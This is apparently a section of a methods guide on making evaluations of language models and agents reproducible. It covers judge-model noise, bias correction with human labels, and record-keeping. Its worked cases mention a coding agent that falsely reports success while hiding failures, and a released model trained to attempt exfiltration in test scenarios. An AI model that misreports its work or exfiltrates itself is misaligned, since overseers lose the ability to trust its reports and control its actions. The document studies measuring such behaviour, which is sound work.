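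The choice of judge also changed the study's main result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama judge gave 32% of requests more than one label across 20 responses, while the Claude judge did so for 27.3%. Across both models, the share was 26.8%, and it fell to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed. Larsen warns against treating that drop as a measure of judge noise, because discarding disputed responses also removes borderline ones that the model really produced.

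A single judge can also give the same text different labels. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Both models ran on the same inference software with the same settings, so a setup that is nearly repeatable for one model may not be for another. When the texts are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The Claude judge gave mixed labels to identical texts for 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen requests. Qwen seemed to change its behaviour on 81 requests at temperature zero, and for at least 9 of these the apparent change came from the judge.

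Over all temperatures, the Claude judge gave different labels to the two responses in 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses. Larsen had not set a temperature for the judge, so it ran at the provider's default of 1.0, which probably contributed. If the 3.61% rate applied to the coding agent's 40 logs, judging them again would have a 77% chance of changing at least one label, and one changed label can be enough to move a p-value across 0.05.

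Published figures can also change between versions of a paper. Larsen's paper is in its fourth version, and the October 2026 text gives the share of requests misclassified from a single response as 7.5% in one place and 7.6% in another. The discrepancy is trivial, but it is good practice to name the version when quoting a number from a revised paper.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers often check a judge model against a small set of human labels, report good agreement, and then run their tests on the judge's labels alone. Arawjo simulated this practice and found that good agreement doesn't prevent false findings. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no labels, higher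 kappa reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false positive rate of about 37%.

Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between the topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six judge models from six companies, which agreed well with the raters' scores (a weighted kappa of 0.66 in a sample of 30 essays per topic). But a standard test on the models' scores gave p = 0.00019, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The models had scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low. Those biases are small on a five-point scale, but the largest significant gap between topics was only 0.17 points.

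The remedy is to use the human labels to estimate the judge's bias, then carry the uncertainty of that estimate into the final interval. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For a rate, with the judge's label and the person's label both written as 0 or 1,

corrected rate = judge's rate on the N outputs without human labels + average of (human label − judge label) over the n outputs with them

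In this invented example, a judge model labels N = 400 outputs in each arm, and a person and the judge both label a further n = 50, chosen at random. The squared standard error is the variance of the judge's labels divided by N, plus the variance of the differences between the person's and the judge's labels divided by n.

| | Standard version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge, of 400 | 32 (8%) | 60 (15%) |
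| Flagged by the judge, of the further 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong flags among those | 1 | 3 |
| Real cases the judge missed | 1 | 0 |
| Correction | 0 points | −6 points |
| Corrected rate | 8% | 9% |
| Standard error | 3.1 points | 3.8 points |

Fisher's test on the judge's labels gives p = 0.003. After the correction, the gap is 1 point, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 11. Subtracting the bias but keeping the standard errors of the 400 labels would have made the interval about half as wide as it should be.

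In Arawjo's essay example, a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. Repeating the correction with 300 random choices of those essays gave a false finding 3.7% of the time. The correction can also recover a real difference that the judge's scores miss. In a synthetic example, scores from a judge that rewarded length showed no benefit from a prompt that made writing plainer and shorter, although the true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25. With 15 human labels per condition, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points.

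The method requires that the human-labelled outputs be a random sample from each arm and that nobody has used them to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than on the rest. If a person and a judge agree on all 30 outputs, the formula sets the judge's error rate to zero, although by the same reasoning as for zero cases it could be as high as 9.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to each condition, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes, and disclosing this. If a behaviour's true rate is 2%, a random sample of 30 outputs has a 55% chance of containing no cases, so it often can't show whether the judge misses real ones.

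Arawjo also gives a formula for how much a judge model helps. If a person labels n of N outputs in total, and ρ is the correlation between the person's and the judge's labels, the result is about as precise as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

human labels would be on their own. With 30 human labels among 300 outputs and ρ² = 0.4, that is about 47. If a person labels all 20 outputs in an arm, n equals N and the judge adds nothing. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, more than the whole sample in a comparison of 20 and 20. At that size, someone should simply read every output without knowing which arm it came from.

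### A note that reads "7/20"

All of these corrections require the outputs or the judge, and sometimes a team has neither. In this invented case, a researcher on the coding-agent team finds the line "false reports, retrained: 7/20" in an old planning document. Nobody kept the judge's prompt, the list of excluded runs or the exact model version. The team has since retrained the agent again and, with a well-documented procedure, found 2 false reports in 20 runs. It would like to say the problem has become less common.

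The new procedure counts a run as a false report only if the final message claims success and never discloses the failure. It replaces any run that crashes. The old note could have meant several things. For each possible meaning, the table gives the count that the new procedure would have produced.

| What "7/20" may have meant | Old count under the new procedure | Fisher's p-value against 2 of 20 |
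|---|---|---|
| The same thing as now | 7 of 20 | 0.127 |
| Five of the 7 disclosed the failure further down | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| The judge flagged twice as many runs as it should have | 3 or 4 of 20 | 1 or 0.661 |
| Six of the 7 flags were mistakes | 1 of 20 | 1 |
| Ten runs crashed and counted as clean | 7 of 10 | 0.002 |
| Seven runs passed and 13 failed | 13 of 20 | 0.0008 |

The same two numbers are therefore compatible with a large improvement, no change, or a slight worsening. The table leaves out other possibilities. The 20 runs might have covered 20 tasks or repeated one, and the task might have been harder than the current one. The runs might have used an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), or a model name that the provider has since reassigned to a newer model. Someone might also have tried six prompt wordings and recorded only the worst result.

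Neither a more extreme new result nor a larger new sample would help. If the new count were 0 of 20, Fisher's test would give p = 0.008, but only under the first interpretation of the note. After 2,000 runs of the new version, the team would know its rate to within about 1.5 percentage points but would know no more about the old version's rate.

### A released model that retraining did not reproduce

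Parts of a procedure can be lost even when researchers publish a lot. De la Fuente and Conmy worked from a version of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained and released, trained their own versions on the same main dataset, and measured all of them in the same two scenarios.

| Model | Murder | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Li and colleagues | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Retrained on the main dataset | 5.3% | 0% to 0.7% |
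| Retrained with a reconstruction of the extra instruction data | 4.0% | 1.3% |

The murder rates match well, but the exfiltration rates differ by more than chance can explain, since 14.7% of 300 outputs is 44 cases and 0.7% is 2. De la Fuente and Conmy describe the released model's exfiltration rate as a stable "fingerprint" that their retrained versions lack. Something in the original training produced it, but they don't identify what. A small formatting choice could be enough, since they warn that using one setting for examples with and without written reasoning can teach the model to leave its reasoning blank, which weakens the trained behaviour.

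The loss did limited damage because the model was public. De la Fuente and Conmy could measure it again, and they found a combined rate of 10.8%, compared with 10.1% the first time. They then compared training methods using only versions they had trained themselves. If Li and colleagues had published a rate but no model, a reader who retrained the model and saw almost no exfiltration could not have told whether the original rate or the retraining was wrong.

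In Larsen's data, the field for each request's category of harm was empty, so Larsen assigned categories afterwards by searching for keywords. Of the 876 requests, 292 matched no keyword. The finding that requests for copyrighted text were the least stable depends on that search. Larsen discloses this, so readers can allow for it.

### The record to keep

A count is reproducible if someone who wasn't involved could rerun the comparison and label the outputs the same way. For a comparison like the coding agent's, this requires the following.

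| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text, including any system prompt, chat template and tool descriptions, and how the team chose them |
| Model | The exact version or checkpoint, the provider, and the date and time of each run |
| Sampling | Temperature and other settings, including those left at their defaults; seeds; length limit; outputs per prompt |
| Software | The inference engine, library versions, hardware and batch size, if the team runs the model itself |
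| Agent environment | The code that runs the agent, its tools, its time limits and the state of its files at the start |
| Outputs | Every response or log in full, including failed runs |
| Judge | The model version or person, the full instructions, the temperature, and the rule that turns the judge's reply into a label |
| Labels | One per output, with any later changes and the reason for them |
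| Exclusions | How many runs the team started, which ones it dropped and why |
| Batches | Which outputs and labels came from the same session, and the baseline result in each |
| Analysis | The comparison planned beforehand, the name of the test, one-sided or two-sided, and the code |

Larsen's published configuration covers much of this list, including the graphics card and the five seeds. It also gives the rule for reading the judge's reply, which is to take whichever of the three label words appears first. Under that rule, a reply such as "I would not call this COMPLY; it is a REFUSE" would count as compliance, and nobody could detect the error from the rates alone.

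The outputs matter most, because a team can judge them again with a better judge but can't regenerate them if the provider has withdrawn the model. They are also cheap to store. Logs from the 40 agent runs would take up a few hundred megabytes even at two million tokens per run, while repeating the runs would cost $800.

Evaluation software can save much of the record automatically. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, writes a log file for each evaluation with the task, the model, the settings, the full transcripts and the scores. Inspect can't record decisions people make outside it, such as dropping a run after reading it. De la Fuente and Conmy publish an index that links each arm to its starting model, training data, seeds, evaluation outputs and known caveats, although they withhold some raw outputs because they are too large or too sensitive.

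A short note can be enough if it gives the essentials and the location of the remaining details. The team's old line could have read: "False reports on task 14: retrained agent (checkpoint 3) 7 of 20, standard agent 2 of 20, same day, alternating runs. 42 runs started, 2 dropped after crashes, both standard. Temperature 1. Judge prompt 4; all 40 labels checked by hand. Logs in the shared folder."

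Official guidance covers part of this. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models. According to a comment from Princeton University researchers, the draft has three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), builds on the NIST draft. It sets out the same reporting principles for developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers, partly so that readers can compare their results.

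The third document is a guide to automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation. It does not cover how to interpret results, adversarial testing or evaluations of agents. According to the guide, many of its practices also apply to agents, but agents raise further issues, such as their reliability, the code around the model and the configuration of the environment they run in. Teams that test agents for rare misbehaviour therefore have to combine several documents.

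Arawjo complains that such guidance recommends reporting confidence intervals and allowing for judge errors but often doesn't specify which methods to use, particularly for small samples. Arawjo's own checklist for studies with judge models partly fills this gap. It covers the judge's version, prompt and settings, how the researchers chose the outputs for human labelling, who the human raters were, how well they agreed with one another and with the judge, and which correction the researchers applied.

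### When the record is gone

A team with an undocumented number can re-measure it without new runs if it still has the raw outputs from both arms. It can shuffle the outputs, remove anything that reveals which arm they came from, and have one judge label them all. Reading 40 agent logs this way takes about ten hours. This rules out differences in judging as an explanation for the gap between the arms, but not differences in how the team ran them.

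If the outputs are gone but both models still exist, the team should run both again in the same session, in alternating order, with one judge and with exclusion rules written down beforehand. Rerunning only the new version would leave the comparison uninterpretable. The old counts can't be used, so the new sample has to be large enough by itself. For rates of 10% and 35%, that means the 50 runs per model calculated earlier, at a cost of $2,000.

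The new counts then replace the old one, whatever they are. Adding the old 7 of 20 to the new results would mix in a count produced by an unknown procedure. Keeping the old count only when the rerun agrees with it would be another way of selecting results.

If the old model no longer exists either, for instance because the provider has retired it, the comparison is impossible and the team should withdraw any claim that depends on it. If the number has to remain in a document for historical reasons, it should always appear with a label such as "7 of 20; judge, exclusions and model version not recorded; not comparable with later results", so that nobody charts it next to the 2 of 20.
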